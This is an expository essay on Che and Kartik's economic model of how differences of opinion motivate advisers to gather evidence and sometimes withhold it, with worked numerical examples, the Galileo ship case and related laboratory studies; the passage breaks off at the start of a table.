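# Differences of opinion as incentives for advisers to gather and reveal evidence

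## Advice, prior beliefs and evidence that can be hidden but not forged

Decision-makers often depend on others for the facts, as a minister depends on civil servants or a journal editor on referees. How hard an adviser looks for evidence and how much of it he passes on both depend on how far he agrees with the person he advises. An adviser who thinks the decision-maker is wrong has a reason to search for evidence that might change her mind, but also a reason to withhold any that would confirm her view. Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik modelled this trade-off mathematically in *Opinions as Incentives* (2009). Dissenters are usually valued for bringing ideas nobody else would have had. Che and Kartik assumed that they bring no such advantage, and asked whether disagreement would still be worth having.

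### Galileo's ship

Their opening example is Galileo. Most people in the early 17th century believed the Earth stood still, and they had an argument that seemed decisive. If the Earth turned, the ground would move hundreds of yards while a stone fell from a tower, so the stone would land far from the tower's foot. Dropped stones land close to the foot.

Galileo thought the Earth moved, so he needed an argument that would persuade people who thought otherwise. In his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), the character who speaks for him proposes a test in a closed cabin below decks on a large ship, with some flies, a tub of fish and a bottle that drips into a narrow-necked vessel underneath. While the ship lies still, the flies go equally to all sides and the drops fall into the vessel. When the ship sails at any steady speed, nothing in the cabin changes, and nobody inside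 can tell whether the ship is moving. The drops share the ship's motion, just as a stone dropped from a tower would share the tower's motion if the Earth moved. A stone that lands at the foot of the tower is therefore no evidence either way.

Galileo had already described the same cabin test eight years earlier, in the *Lettera a Francesco Ingoli* (1624), a reply to a churchman who had written against the Copernican system. He also reported a simpler trial there. His opponents held that a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands towards the stern. Galileo answered that they had never tried it, that he had, and that the stone lands in the same place whether the ship moves or not. He added that reasoning had firmly persuaded him of the result before he made the trial, so the trial was useful to him mainly because other people still doubted it.

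Che and Kartik think it is probably no coincidence that Galileo, who had a sun-centred astronomy to defend, came up with the principle of relativity. One famous case is weak evidence, and Galileo differed from his critics in talent as well as opinion. But he does fit both halves of the trade-off, in which an adviser who disagrees has a stronger motive both to look for evidence and to hide what hurts his case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Galileo Galilei* (2005) describes him as an "opportunistic polemicist" who often used the most incisive argument available, which suggests he would not have volunteered awkward results.

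The ship also illustrates the kind of evidence that Che and Kartik have in mind. Galileo could have said nothing about a trial that went badly for him. He could not easily have invented one, since anybody with a ship could repeat it. Economists call such evidence verifiable: the adviser can withhold it but cannot forge it, because the decision-maker can check it once she sees it. (Galileo's complaint about Ingoli's side was precisely that they reported trials they had never made, so the assumption holds only where somebody actually checks.)

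### How two people can disagree and want the same thing

A prior is what someone believes about an unknown fact before seeing new evidence. Bayesian updating revises that belief by multiplying the odds they gave a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Che and Kartik illustrate open disagreement with a firm that must choose which of two technologies to invest in. All the employees want the better one, but nobody knows which it is and their beliefs differ. Suppose an engineer gives the new technology a 70% chance of being better, while the manager who will decide gives it 30%. They run a trial that picks the better technology three times in four, and it favours the new one. That result is three times as likely if the new technology is better than if it is worse, so the engineer's odds on it go from 7:3 to 21:3, or 87.5%, and the manager's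 go from 3:7 to 9:7, or about 56%. Both update by the same rule, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 31. A second favourable trial would take them to about 95% and 79%.

Before the trial, the manager thinks there is a 40% chance that it will favour the new technology. The average of her two possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 30%, the figure she started with, because no Bayesian can expect evidence to push her own belief in a particular direction. But the engineer puts the chance of a favourable result at 60%, so he expects the manager's belief to rise to about 39% on average. She expects his to fall from 70% to about 61%. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, proved a general version of this result. Roughly, when two people have different priors, each believes that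 a more informative experiment will on average bring the other's belief closer to their own prior. An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker therefore expects evidence to move her towards his view, which gives him an extra reason to gather it.

Many economists are uneasy about different priors. Game theory usually assumes that everybody starts with the same prior, so that people differ only because they have seen different things. Under that assumption, a manager who learned that the engineer's estimate was 70% would conclude that he knew something and adjust her own. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with a common prior cannot go on disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge. Che and Kartik drop the assumption of a common prior. Their decision-maker knows the adviser's opinion exactly and does not change her own, because she attributes his opinion to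 his prior, not to anything he has seen.

Che and Kartik say that people may simply have different prior beliefs, just as they have different tastes, or may interpret the same public information differently for psychological or cultural reasons. They also think it is sometimes more plausible that colleagues disagree about the facts than that they have very different aims. There is some evidence that priors differ in practice. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, cite Patton and Timmermann (2010), who found that differences in prior beliefs explain much of the variation among forecasts of growth and inflation.

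A more technical worry is whether people with different priors would settle into an equilibrium, where each correctly anticipates what the other will do. People are usually expected to reach one by learning from experience. But if they had enough experience to learn about each other, they would presumably learn about the facts as well, and their disagreement would wear away. Che and Kartik concede that learning is harder to invoke when priors differ. They reply that many of their main points still hold when both people see the evidence as it comes in, and that case needs much weaker assumptions about how people reason.

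### The model, step by step

The unknown fact is a number, ω. In the firm's case it could be the right amount to spend on the new technology, measured from the manager's current best guess, so that zero means "what she would spend today" and 5 means five million more. She chooses an action a, also a number. Afterwards she and the adviser both receive the same payoff:

−(a − ω)²

If they knew ω, both would want a = ω. A miss of 2 produces four times the loss of a miss of 1. Someone who is unsure of ω does best by choosing the mean of her belief. Her expected loss is the variance of that belief plus the squared distance between her action and the mean, and her choice of action affects only the distance.

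The decision-maker's prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ₀². The adviser's prior has the same variance but mean μ, which is their difference of opinion. Without evidence, she chooses 0, while he would have her choose μ. Both know all this. An adviser with μ = 0 is like-minded. Advisers differ only in μ, so one with a large μ is no better at research than a like-minded one and has the same research costs. Any benefit from disagreement must therefore come from its effect on the adviser's incentives.

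The adviser moves first. He chooses an effort level p, the probability that his search succeeds, at a private cost c(p). The marginal cost of effort starts near zero, rises with p, and becomes prohibitive as p nears a ceiling below 1. Every adviser in the model therefore makes some effort, but none can guarantee a result. If the search succeeds, he sees a signal s, equal to ω plus random noise with variance σ₁². If it fails, he sees nothing.

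If he then has a signal, he can show it as it is or stay silent. If he has none, he can only stay silent, and he cannot prove that he found nothing. The decision-maker observes neither his effort nor the outcome of his search, so when he reports nothing, she must judge how likely it is that he had nothing to report. Then she acts. In equilibrium, her guesses about his effort and concealment are correct, and his choices are the best he can make given how she will respond.

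The decision-maker cannot pay the adviser according to his effort or his findings. Che and Kartik have wider cases in mind than firms, where this assumption may sound odd. A lobbyist, a supreme court justice or a scientist who wants to sway the public often has no contract with the audience, and government agencies restrict incentive pay. In Galileo's case, the decision-maker is the educated public and the "action" is just the opinion it forms. The adviser's motivation throughout is that he cares what the decision-maker decides.

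### What evidence does to the disagreement

Suppose the adviser shows her s. A Bayesian with a normal prior of mean m averages s and m, weighting each by its precision (one divided by its variance):

(s/σ₁² + m/σ₀²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₀²)

Multiply top and bottom by σ₀²σ₁² and this becomes

ρs + (1 − ρ)m, where ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²).

The weight on the evidence, ρ, lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the signal is precise or when people were very unsure to begin with. The decision-maker has m = 0, so she now wants the action ρs. The adviser has m = μ, so he wants ρs + (1 − ρ)μ. The difference is what Che and Kartik call the interim bias:

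B = (1 − ρ)μ

If μ = 5, σ₀² = 4 and σ₁² = 1, then ρ is 0.8 and B is 1. If the signal is 3, she wants to spend 2.4 and he wants to spend 3.4. If it is −3, she wants −2.4 and he wants −1.4. Whatever the signal, the disagreement falls from 5 to 1. With a noisier signal (σ₁² = 4), it falls only to 2.5. Ten independent signals of that quality would still leave a gap of about 0.45, and only perfect evidence would remove it.

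The constant gap comes from the normal distribution. In the technology example, which has just two possibilities, the remaining disagreement depends on the result and can even grow. Two people who give a claim 10% and 1% will be at 25% and about 3% after one favourable trial. The normal case lets Che and Kartik use a single number for the conflict that remains after the evidence is in. They also assume that both people agree on how reliable the signal is, but much real disagreement is about whether the test was any good.

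B matters because it persists even though both people want the same thing. The adviser thinks the decision maker will respond to the signal slightly wrongly. He would therefore rather she did not see some signals, and she knows this when he has nothing to show her.

### Earlier work on biased advice

Che and Kartik built on two older bodies of theory. One began with Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which an expert already knows the fact, wants a somewhat different action than the decision-maker does, and can make only unverifiable claims, with no direct penalty for lying. In equilibrium he can convey no more than rough ranges, such as "low" or "high", which get coarser as his goals move away from hers. The other, due to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, dealt with evidence that people can hide but not falsify. Much of the work in both took the expert's knowledge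 as given, which left little room for bias to be useful.

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, found a use for biased advice. If a general who nearly always favours intervention advises a president to stay out, his advice is more striking than the same advice from a neutral colleague, because it must have taken a lot to persuade him. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, where leaders answer for their mistakes and so have particular reason to value such a warning. Calvert also showed that a rational decision-maker should sometimes seek advice that leans her own way, which might otherwise look like weakness. The gain comes from how she interprets a recommendation, not from anyone gathering more evidence.

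*Motives and implementation* (1998), by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, compares experts who care only about the right public decision with experts who also want their own recommendation accepted. When experts care only about the decision, every procedure for collecting their opinions has an equilibrium that misses the best decision, but when they also want their recommendation accepted, there is a procedure whose only equilibrium reaches it.

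Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) is about how to pay people to put effort into finding reasons on both sides of a question. If one person searches for both and his reward depends on the decision, a good argument for and a good argument against cancel out, so he gains little from finding the second. Hiring two advocates, one for each side, avoids this. In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser makes a single search and his only reward is the decision itself.

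Not all the earlier results agree. Dur and Swank, in *Producing and Manipulating Information* (2005), studied a yes-or-no decision and found that a moderate adviser values information more than one who already leans to one side. A decision-maker who leans to one side may therefore do better with a more moderate adviser, while an undecided one should pick someone like herself. Che and Kartik attribute the difference to the kind of decision. In their model the action can be any number, so no position counts as moderate, and the decision-maker benefits from an adviser whose opinion is distant from her own.

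The closest forerunner is a 2004 working paper by Eric Van den Steen on the costs and benefits of homogeneity in firms. He found the persuasion effect independently, and Che and Kartik learned of his paper only after finishing their first draft. His later paper, *Culture Clash*, describes how shared beliefs bring more delegation, faster coordination and more communication, but less experimentation and less collection of information. The 2004 model had only two possible signals and two possible decisions, and it focused mainly on how several people coordinate their actions. It did not cover an adviser who alone sees the evidence and can withhold it.

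## Why an adviser withholds evidence, and why silence counts against him

If only the adviser sees the evidence, he can withhold it. How much he gains by doing so depends on what the decision-maker concludes when the adviser reports nothing.

### When she knows he has evidence

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that hiding evidence can be pointless. Suppose a seller has an inspection report that scores his machine from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. He can show or withhold the report but cannot alter it, and he wants the highest price he can get. The buyer knows he has the report and pays a price equal to the score she expects. If every seller kept quiet, she would pay 50, so any seller with a score above 50 would do better to show his report. The remaining silent sellers would then average 25, so those above 25 would also show their reports, and the silent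 average would fall to 12.5. This continues until the buyer treats silence as a score of 0. Economists call this process unravelling.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point to two conditions behind the result. The seller must always want a higher response from the buyer, and the buyer must be able to respond in fine steps, as she can with a price. If she can only buy or refuse, a seller with a good machine may be content to stay quiet, as sellers of slightly worse ones do, because she buys from them all. The result also requires the buyer to know that the seller has a report. That is doubtful for an adviser who has to look for evidence, because he will sometimes find none.

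### When he may have found nothing

The usual starting point for this case is a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye. Suppose only half of all sellers have a report, and the rest cannot prove that they have none. If the buyer pays t to a silent seller, everyone holding a score below t will hide it. The silent sellers are then the half without reports, whose machines average 50, and a fraction t/100 of the other half, whose machines average t/2. The buyer's price is right when it equals the average over everyone who is silent:

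t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100)

The solution is about 41. Sellers with scores below 41 can now hide them, because the buyer cannot tell these sellers from those who have no report. If 90% of sellers have reports, the price a silent seller gets drops to 24. As the share approaches 100%, that price approaches 0 and unravelling returns.

Che and Kartik's adviser is in the same position, since his search can fail, and they cite a 1994 paper by Hyun Song Shin for the point that unravelling then stops short. But the adviser and the seller hide different evidence because they want different things. The seller wants a high price whatever the machine is worth, while the adviser wants the right decision and only thinks that the decision-maker will respond to the evidence slightly wrongly.

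### Which signals the adviser hides

Take an adviser whose interim bias B is above zero, so that whatever the signal says, he wants an action B higher than the one she would choose. Let a be the action she takes when he reports nothing. If he shows her a signal s, she chooses ρs, where ρ is the weight she puts on the evidence. He would like her to choose ρs + B, so showing the signal leaves her exactly B below his ideal. Hiding it is at least as good for him whenever a lies within B of that ideal, that is, between ρs and ρs + 2B. Solving for s, he hides every signal in the interval

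from a/ρ − 2B/ρ to a/ρ

and shows everything else. The interval is 2B/ρ long.

At the top end, s = a/ρ, he is indifferent between showing and hiding the signal because she would take the action a either way. He shows any signal above that point because it would raise her action, which he always thinks is too low. He hides signals a little below it because they would lower her action when he already thinks it too low. As signals get worse, his own opinion falls too. At the bottom end he is indifferent again, because showing the signal would leave her action B below his ideal and hiding it would leave her action B above. He shows signals below that point because silence would lead her to spend far more than even he now thinks right. Che and Kartik's adviser therefore hides only moderately unwelcome evidence, whereas the seller in Dye's case hides every bad score.

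With the figures used earlier for the firm (μ = 5, ρ = 0.8 and B = 1, in millions), the interval of signals he hides is 2.5 long. For a like-minded adviser, B is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point and he shows everything. For an adviser who prefers lower actions than she does, the result is the mirror image.

### What she makes of his silence

The position of the interval depends on a, and a depends on what she thinks he is hiding. Let p be the probability, in her view, that his search succeeded. Let q be the probability she gives to a signal falling in the interval, and m the average of such signals. Her best action on silence is then

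a = ρ × pqm ÷ (pq + 1 − p)

which is the average of two possibilities. Either he is sitting on a signal worth about ρm to her, or he found nothing and she should stay at zero.

Suppose that p is one half for the firm. If the manager started by taking silence at face value, with a = 0, the adviser would hide all signals between −2.5 and 0. All of those signals favor spending less, so she should cut her action on silence to about −0.24. He would then prefer to show her signals just below zero and hide those between −2.80 and −0.30. She would cut again, to −0.28, and the adjustments would shrink until her action settled at about −0.29, with signals from −2.87 to −0.37 hidden. Che and Kartik's first proposition is that there is always exactly one such equilibrium, in which his choice of what to hide is best for him given her action on silence, and her action correctly accounts for what he hides.

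They call her downward shift the prejudicial effect. An adviser who searched honestly and found nothing suffers from it as much as one who is hiding a signal. Her suspicion is still reasonable, because she expects about a third of successful searches to produce a signal that he would hide. He expects signals around 5, so he puts the figure below 1%, and her suspicion seems almost groundless to him. The two of them disagree about how much he is likely to be hiding for the same reason that they disagree about the decision.

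The effect grows with the difference of opinion. When B is 2 rather than 1, the interval is twice as long and her action when he is silent falls to −0.47. But as long as she thinks there is an even chance that he found nothing, no adviser can push that action below about −0.49, however far his opinion is from hers.

The penalty for silence rises steeply with the effort she expects of him. If she thinks his search succeeds four times in five, her action on silence falls from −0.29 to −0.86, so silence hurts an adviser more if he has a reputation for thoroughness. The penalty depends on the effort she expects rather than his actual effort, because she cannot see how hard he worked. If she were certain that he had a signal, her action on silence would never settle. The average of the hidden signals is always below the top end of the interval, so she would always want to cut further, and the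 outcome would unravel as it does for Grossman and Milgrom. Che and Kartik rule this out by capping the chance of success below 1.

Their second proposition is that if every adviser had the same chance of finding evidence, a like-minded one would be uniquely the best choice. He passes on whatever he finds, while any other adviser sometimes hides a signal, and the decision maker can only lose by seeing less. Any case for an adviser who disagrees must therefore rest on the effort he puts into finding evidence. The prejudicial effect adds to that effort, since he escapes suspicion by finding something to show.

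Che and Kartik apply this to Galileo, suggesting that the public may have been rational to accept his view slowly, because people with unorthodox opinions may keep contrary evidence to themselves. More generally, they think establishments are right to dismiss unorthodox theories, but only until somebody proves them rigorously.

So far the adviser can only show the signal intact or hide it. Che and Kartik also sketch a version in which he can distort it, which lowers his payoff more when the distortion is larger or the evidence is more precise. An adviser whose opinion is further from the decision maker's distorts more, so she is suspicious of his reports as well as his silence. She responds by staying closer to her own prior, though less so when the evidence is precise.

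### What people do in the laboratory

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested what people choose to show and how far their audience allows for that choice. Their subjects were 414 undergraduates at Columbia and New York University. In each round a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal chances. Both urns held balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the yellow urn 10% were As and 45% were Ds. The adviser saw the colour of the urn and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show the decision-maker up to a fixed number of them. The decision-maker then stated how likely she thought it was that the urn was red. She earned more the more accurate her estimate was, while the adviser earned more the higher it was.

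The experimenters varied how many balls the adviser saw and how many he could show, and everyone knew both numbers. Participants changed partners every round for 30 rounds, and the analysis covers the last 15. In the table, balls score from 4 for an A to 1 for a D, and an unshown ball counts as a D. An adviser who picked balls at random would average 2.5. The equilibrium values, in brackets, are what would result if advisers always showed their best balls and decision-makers correctly allowed for this.

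| Balls he could show, out of those he saw | Average grade shown | Correlation between the true colour and her guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.31 (2.57) | 0.31 (0.44) |
| 1 of 10 | 3.63 (3.83) | 0.26 (0.38) |
| 1 of 50 | 3.61 (4.00) | 0.23 (0.06) |
| 3 of 3 | 2.27 (2.52) | 0.59 (0.69) |
| 3 of 10 | 3.24 (3.52) | 0.62 (0.84) |
| 3 of 50 | 3.54 (3.98) | 0.15 (0.22) |

Advisers who could show everything they saw often hid some of it. With a single ball, they showed it 66% of the time, compared with at least 78% in equilibrium. This rate is a range because whether they show a D makes no difference in equilibrium. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they showed almost as many as the rules allowed, and picked the good ones. Fifty-six percent of advisers made the choice that would serve them best in equilibrium in at least four out of five rounds.

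A minority instead showed good balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, apparently because they did not want to mislead. Farina and colleagues call them deception-averse. They made up 17% of the advisers who could show 3 balls of 50, and they averaged 51 points a round, against 65 for those who played close to the equilibrium. Because of them, advisers with 50 balls gave away more than they should have in theory.

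The decision-makers understood that they were seeing a selection, but did not correct for it enough. When the adviser showed a single A, they put the chance of red at 82% on average if it was his only ball, and at 64% if he had picked it from 50. Across the treatments with 10 or 50 balls, they discounted evidence that looked equally good by 64% to 80% of the amount that the advisers' actual behaviour justified. They also did not lower their guesses enough when the adviser stayed silent. When an adviser who could have shown everything showed nothing, their guesses were too high by 10 points out of 100 with one ball and by 15 with three. Their errors about selected evidence were about as large, but they saw selected evidence far more often.

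According to Farina and colleagues, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) also found that people are not suspicious enough when they hear nothing, and that advisers respond by hiding more. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, advisers who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information because they expected their audience to grow more suspicious about whatever they left out, but the audience did not grow more suspicious.

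The students' advisers in these experiments always had evidence, knew the truth, and wanted a high guess whatever the truth was, so the experiments test the logic of hiding evidence and being suspicious of silence, not Che and Kartik's model as a whole. I take them to mean that the prejudicial effect is real but weaker than it should be.

In the firm's case, her action on silence would be between 0 and −0.29. The adviser could then hide mildly unwelcome signals that full suspicion would have forced him to show. The treatments with 10 and 50 balls also point to selective reporting, which Che and Kartik leave out. Their adviser has at most one signal, so he can hide it but can't choose among several. An adviser with many studies can show three sound ones and appear perfectly open, and a rule requiring him to show three would not prevent this.

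### When she does not know which way he leans

So far the decision-maker has known the adviser's opinion exactly, so she has known which way to shift when he says nothing. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) examines what happens when she doesn't know it exactly. The expert always knows the fact and may report any range that contains it, from the exact figure to a uselessly wide range. If she knows that he wants a higher action than she does, even if she doesn't know how much higher, she can assume that the truth is at the bottom of whatever range he reports. He then gains nothing by being vague, and she learns the truth.

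Now suppose the expert might lean up or down, and she does not know which. One expert knows that the figure is 3 and another knows that it is 7, but both want her to choose 5, so both report "between 3 and 7". She cannot assume the worst, because she does not know which end that is. She picks the middle, and both get the choice they wanted. Mezzetti proved that some experts always get their ideal choice in this way. All of them do if leanings up and down are equally likely and equally strong, and the possible facts have no upper or lower limit.

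Lopsided leanings help the decision-maker. If the experts' leanings are spread evenly from 3 below to 5 above, Mezzetti's formula implies that no expert can push her up by more than 1, so an expert who wants 5 more gets 1 more. A strong leaning is therefore less dangerous to her than a hidden one, and experts do best to hide theirs. His example is a washing-machine salesman who may earn more on either of two brands, without the customer knowing which.

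The prejudicial effect would also disappear if the manager thought her adviser equally likely to have μ = 5 or μ = −5. The signals hidden by one kind of adviser would balance those hidden by the other, so she could leave her action on silence at zero, and silence would not count against either kind. The effect arises only if she knows his opinion, or at least its direction.

In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) consider a centrist incumbent who learns whether the left-wing or the right-wing challenger would be better for a voter, and can reveal this or keep quiet. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from the incumbent. If he keeps quiet, she does best to re-elect him. She could make him reveal what he knows by treating silence as a sign that, for example, the left-wing challenger is better, and this is a possible equilibrium. Gieczewski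 and Titova reject it because the incumbent has the same reason to keep quiet whichever challenger is better, so she has no reason to take his silence as a sign of one rather than the other.

### Advisers who dislike open disagreement

Che and Kartik's adviser cares about what the decision-maker does. Some advisers care more about whether she thinks they disagree with her. *Disliking to disagree* (Hoffmann, Khalmetski and Le Quement, 2018) models such an adviser in a setting with two possible facts and a signal that is right with a known probability.

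In the firm with two technologies, suppose the manager puts 30% on the new one and the trial is the same as before. The engineer at 70% will report either result, since both narrow the gap between them. An engineer at 40% is closer to the manager but will report only a trial that favours the old technology. A trial favouring the new one would move him to about 67% and her to 56%, widening the gap from 10 points to 10.4, so he keeps that result to himself. An engineer at 95% hides results that favour the old technology. By the paper's formulas, full reporting is possible for any engineer between about 44% and 88%, and the ideal is 70%, as far above 50% as the manager is below it. An engineer outside that range, unless he agrees with her exactly, reports only the result that suits whichever of them has the more extreme opinion.

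A later version of *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) uses normal distributions, as Che and Kartik did, which makes the contrast sharper. When both people are equally sure of their priors, every signal narrows the gap between their opinions by the same amount, as in Che and Kartik's model. An adviser who wants to seem to agree therefore shows every signal, including those that Che and Kartik's adviser would hide.

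If one of them is surer than the other, the same signal moves the less sure one's belief further. Suppose her prior has mean 0 and variance 1, his has mean 0.5 and variance 4, and the signal's noise has variance 2.25. They would agree at a signal of −0.54. At a signal of 5, he would move to 3.38 and she only to 1.54, widening the gap between them from 0.5 to 1.84. He therefore shows moderate signals and hides extreme ones in both directions, whereas Che and Kartik's adviser hides a band of moderate signals and shows the extremes. The range he is willing to show is centred nearer to the prior mean of whoever is more confident.

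When the two are not equally confident in their opinions, she learns more from this adviser the further his opinion is from hers. If he says nothing, she must allow for the chance that he found nothing, in which case their original disagreement stands in full. A larger disagreement therefore makes silence a worse option for him, and he is more inclined to show his evidence. By contrast, Khalmetski and colleagues found that, other things equal, she learns less as the gap widens if the adviser cares about her actual opinion, as Che and Kartik's does, and is no surer of his prior than she is of hers.

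However, advisers who dislike disagreement also prefer to talk to people who think as they do, so if they choose their own audience, they pick the people who will learn least from them.

Khalmetski and colleagues give some indirect evidence of how common such advisers are. They cite a 2020 survey in which 62% of Americans said the political climate stops them from saying things they believe because others might find them offensive, but the survey concerns causing offence in general, not giving advice as a job. Their argument from incentives is more useful. A doctor advising a patient, or an analyst advising an investor, cares about what the other person will do, and should behave more like Che and Kartik's adviser. A manager who hopes the board will give him a free hand cares about seeming to agree with it, and will show or hide evidence accordingly.

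## Why an adviser who disagrees looks harder for evidence

An adviser in Che and Kartik's model decides how hard to search before he knows what he will find. Since searching is equally hard for every adviser, one works harder than another only if he expects to gain more from a signal. The simplest case is a search whose result everybody sees, because then nobody can hide anything and silence arouses no suspicion.

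### When everybody sees the result

Suppose the manager watches the trial alongside her adviser. If it produces nothing, she knows that it produced nothing, and she keeps to her own best guess of zero. Her adviser thinks the right figure is μ on average. His expected loss is the variance of his belief plus the squared distance between her action and his mean, which comes to

σ₀² + μ²

If the trial produces a signal, both of them become surer of the answer. The variance of each one's belief falls to

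σ̃² = σ₀²σ₁² ÷ (σ₀² + σ₁²)

and the distance between what she does and what he wants shrinks to the interim bias B. His expected loss is now σ̃² + B². What a signal is worth to him, Δ, is the difference:

Δ = (σ₀² − σ̃²) + (μ² − B²)

Che and Kartik call σ₀² − σ̃² uncertainty reduction and μ² − B² persuasion. Uncertainty reduction is the ordinary value of knowing more, and it is the same for every adviser because it does not depend on μ. Persuasion is the value to an adviser of having the decision maker act on an opinion closer to his own. A like-minded adviser gets nothing from persuasion, since μ and B are both zero for him.

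With the firm's figures (μ = 5, σ₀² = 4, σ₁² = 1, and so B = 1), a signal cuts the variance from 4 to 0.8, so the reduction in uncertainty is worth 3.2. Persuasion is worth another 25 − 1 = 24 to this adviser. The signal is therefore worth 27.2 to this adviser and 3.2 to a like-minded one.

How much harder the adviser who disagrees looks for evidence depends on the cost of effort. In one numerical example, Che and Kartik use the cost function c(p) = p²/(1 − p). The adviser's best choice of p is then 1 − 1/√(1 + Δ), so the like-minded adviser succeeds 51% of the time and the one who disagrees 81% of the time. The signal is worth more than eight times as much to the adviser who disagrees, but he is only about 1.6 times as likely to find it, because each further point of probability costs more than the last.

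The disagreement in this example is severe. Each person's prior has a standard deviation of 2, so each thinks the other's best guess is 2.5 standard deviations off. If μ were 1, persuasion would be worth only 0.96 and effort would rise from 51% to 56%. The persuasion term grows with the square of the gap, so a large difference of opinion motivates the adviser much more than a small one.

Imperfect evidence can bring him most of the gain from persuasion. Since B = (1 − ρ)μ, the persuasion term equals ρ(2 − ρ)μ². If she gives the signal a weight of one half, he gets three quarters of the persuasion gain from perfect evidence, because halving a miss cuts its squared loss by three quarters. The uncertainty reduction equals ρσ₀², so it falls in proportion to the weight.

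### Why each expects the other to move

The adviser expects signals to average 5, his best guess about ω, so he expects the manager to end up spending 0.8 × 5 = 4 on average. The manager expects signals to average zero, so she expects no change in her own spending on average, but she expects the adviser's best guess to fall from 5 to 1. They agree that a signal will leave them 1 apart but disagree about where on the scale they will end up.

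Both can be rational and apply Bayes' rule correctly. A Bayesian cannot expect her own belief to move in a particular direction, but she can expect this of someone whose prior belief she thinks is wrong. The adviser gives an 87% chance that the signal will be above 2.5, and the manager gives it 13%, so both would accept an even-money bet against each other.

A real signal usually disappoints them both a little. He hoped she would move up to 4, and she hoped he would move down to 1. If the signal comes out at 2, she moves up only to 1.6 and he moves down only to 2.6.

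The same mutual confidence can delay a deal. Che and Kartik cite Muhamet Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), which models bargaining between people with different priors. Each side expects new information to persuade the other, so both may prefer to wait for it.

### When only the adviser sees the result

Now let the adviser search in private. If he reports nothing, the manager allows for what he may be hiding and chooses an action a on the far side of zero from his opinion. Silence therefore leaves her μ − a from where he wants her, instead of μ. His expected loss without a signal rises by (μ − a)² − μ², and an adviser who shows whatever he finds would value a signal at

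Δ = (σ₀² − σ̃²) + (μ² − B²) + (a² − 2aμ)

Che and Kartik call the new term "avoiding prejudice." It is positive because a and μ have opposite signs, which makes −2aμ positive.

If the manager in the firm expected the 81% effort that the adviser would make if everybody saw the result, she would respond to silence by choosing about −0.9. He would work harder to avoid that action, she would expect him to, and she would become more suspicious of his silence. With the same cost of effort, they settle at a success rate of 84% and an action on silence of about −1. That action is about 6 away from his ideal instead of 5, so his squared loss is 36 instead of 25. The extra 11 is the value of avoiding prejudice, and it raises the worth of a signal to about 38.

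That adds a lot to Δ but little to effort, because the adviser was already working hard. The effect may be even smaller in practice, since the students in Farina and colleagues' experiments were not suspicious enough of silence. If the manager took silence entirely at face value, the term would vanish and the adviser would go back to 81%.

The adviser can also hide a signal, which makes finding one slightly more valuable to him. In the firm, this option adds almost nothing to the value of finding one, because hiding a signal saves him at most B², or 1, and he expects to hide only about one signal in 400. An adviser who is confident in his opinion searches because he expects the evidence to support it, and he doesn't expect to need to hide what he finds.

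### Che and Kartik's third proposition

Their third proposition is that the more an adviser's opinion differs from the decision maker's, in either direction, the more likely he is to find a signal. The proof has to handle a circular dependence, because his effort depends on how the decision maker interprets his silence, and her interpretation depends on how much effort she expects from him.

The same adviser can have several equilibrium levels of effort, because the more thorough the manager thinks he has been, the more she holds silence against him, and the more reason he has to be thorough. Low and high expectations can therefore both turn out to be correct. This cannot happen when everybody sees the result, because the value of a signal then does not depend on her expectations. It also does not happen when the difference of opinion is small enough. With the cost used here, the firm has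 only one equilibrium, at 84%. When there are several, Che and Kartik compare the highest equilibrium effort of one adviser with that of the other.

Suppose the manager replaces an adviser whose opinion is 3 with one whose opinion is 5, but still expects the old level of effort. Suppose also that the new adviser hides exactly the signals his predecessor hid. This may not be his best policy, so a signal is worth at least as much to him as it would be under this policy. Even under this policy, a signal is worth more to him than it was to his predecessor, for three reasons. The manager chooses a lower action when he is silent, because she thinks he has more to hide. He also wants a higher action, so any given response to silence is further from what he wants. Finally, he expects higher signals, which he would be glad to show her.

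The newcomer therefore works harder than she expects, so the old level of effort cannot be an equilibrium for him. As she raises her expectation, his best effort changes continuously, and no signal is worth the effort required near the ceiling on p. Her expectation and his effort must then be equal at some level above the old one. A symmetric argument applies to opinions below hers.

In the model, a search either succeeds or fails, but the adviser's motive to work harder does not depend on this assumption. Che and Kartik also consider an adviser whose effort makes his evidence more precise, and a decision-maker who can see how precise it is. She gives more weight to more precise evidence, so an adviser who expects the evidence to support him has a reason to put in more effort. That reason is stronger the further apart their opinions are.

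### Information validates the prior

The case for persuasion has so far assumed normal distributions, which simplify the arithmetic. But even without them, each of two people expects better evidence to bring the other's belief closer to his own prior. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) set out how far this theorem extends. One experiment is more informative than another if somebody could reproduce the results of the second by adding noise to the first. For example, a trial that is right 90% of the time becomes one that is right 75% of the time if a clerk reverses 19% of its results at random.

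The firm with two technologies gives a quick check. The engineer puts 70% on the new technology and the manager 30%.

| How often the trial is right | Engineer's forecast of the manager's belief | Manager's forecast of the engineer's belief | Gap that both expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
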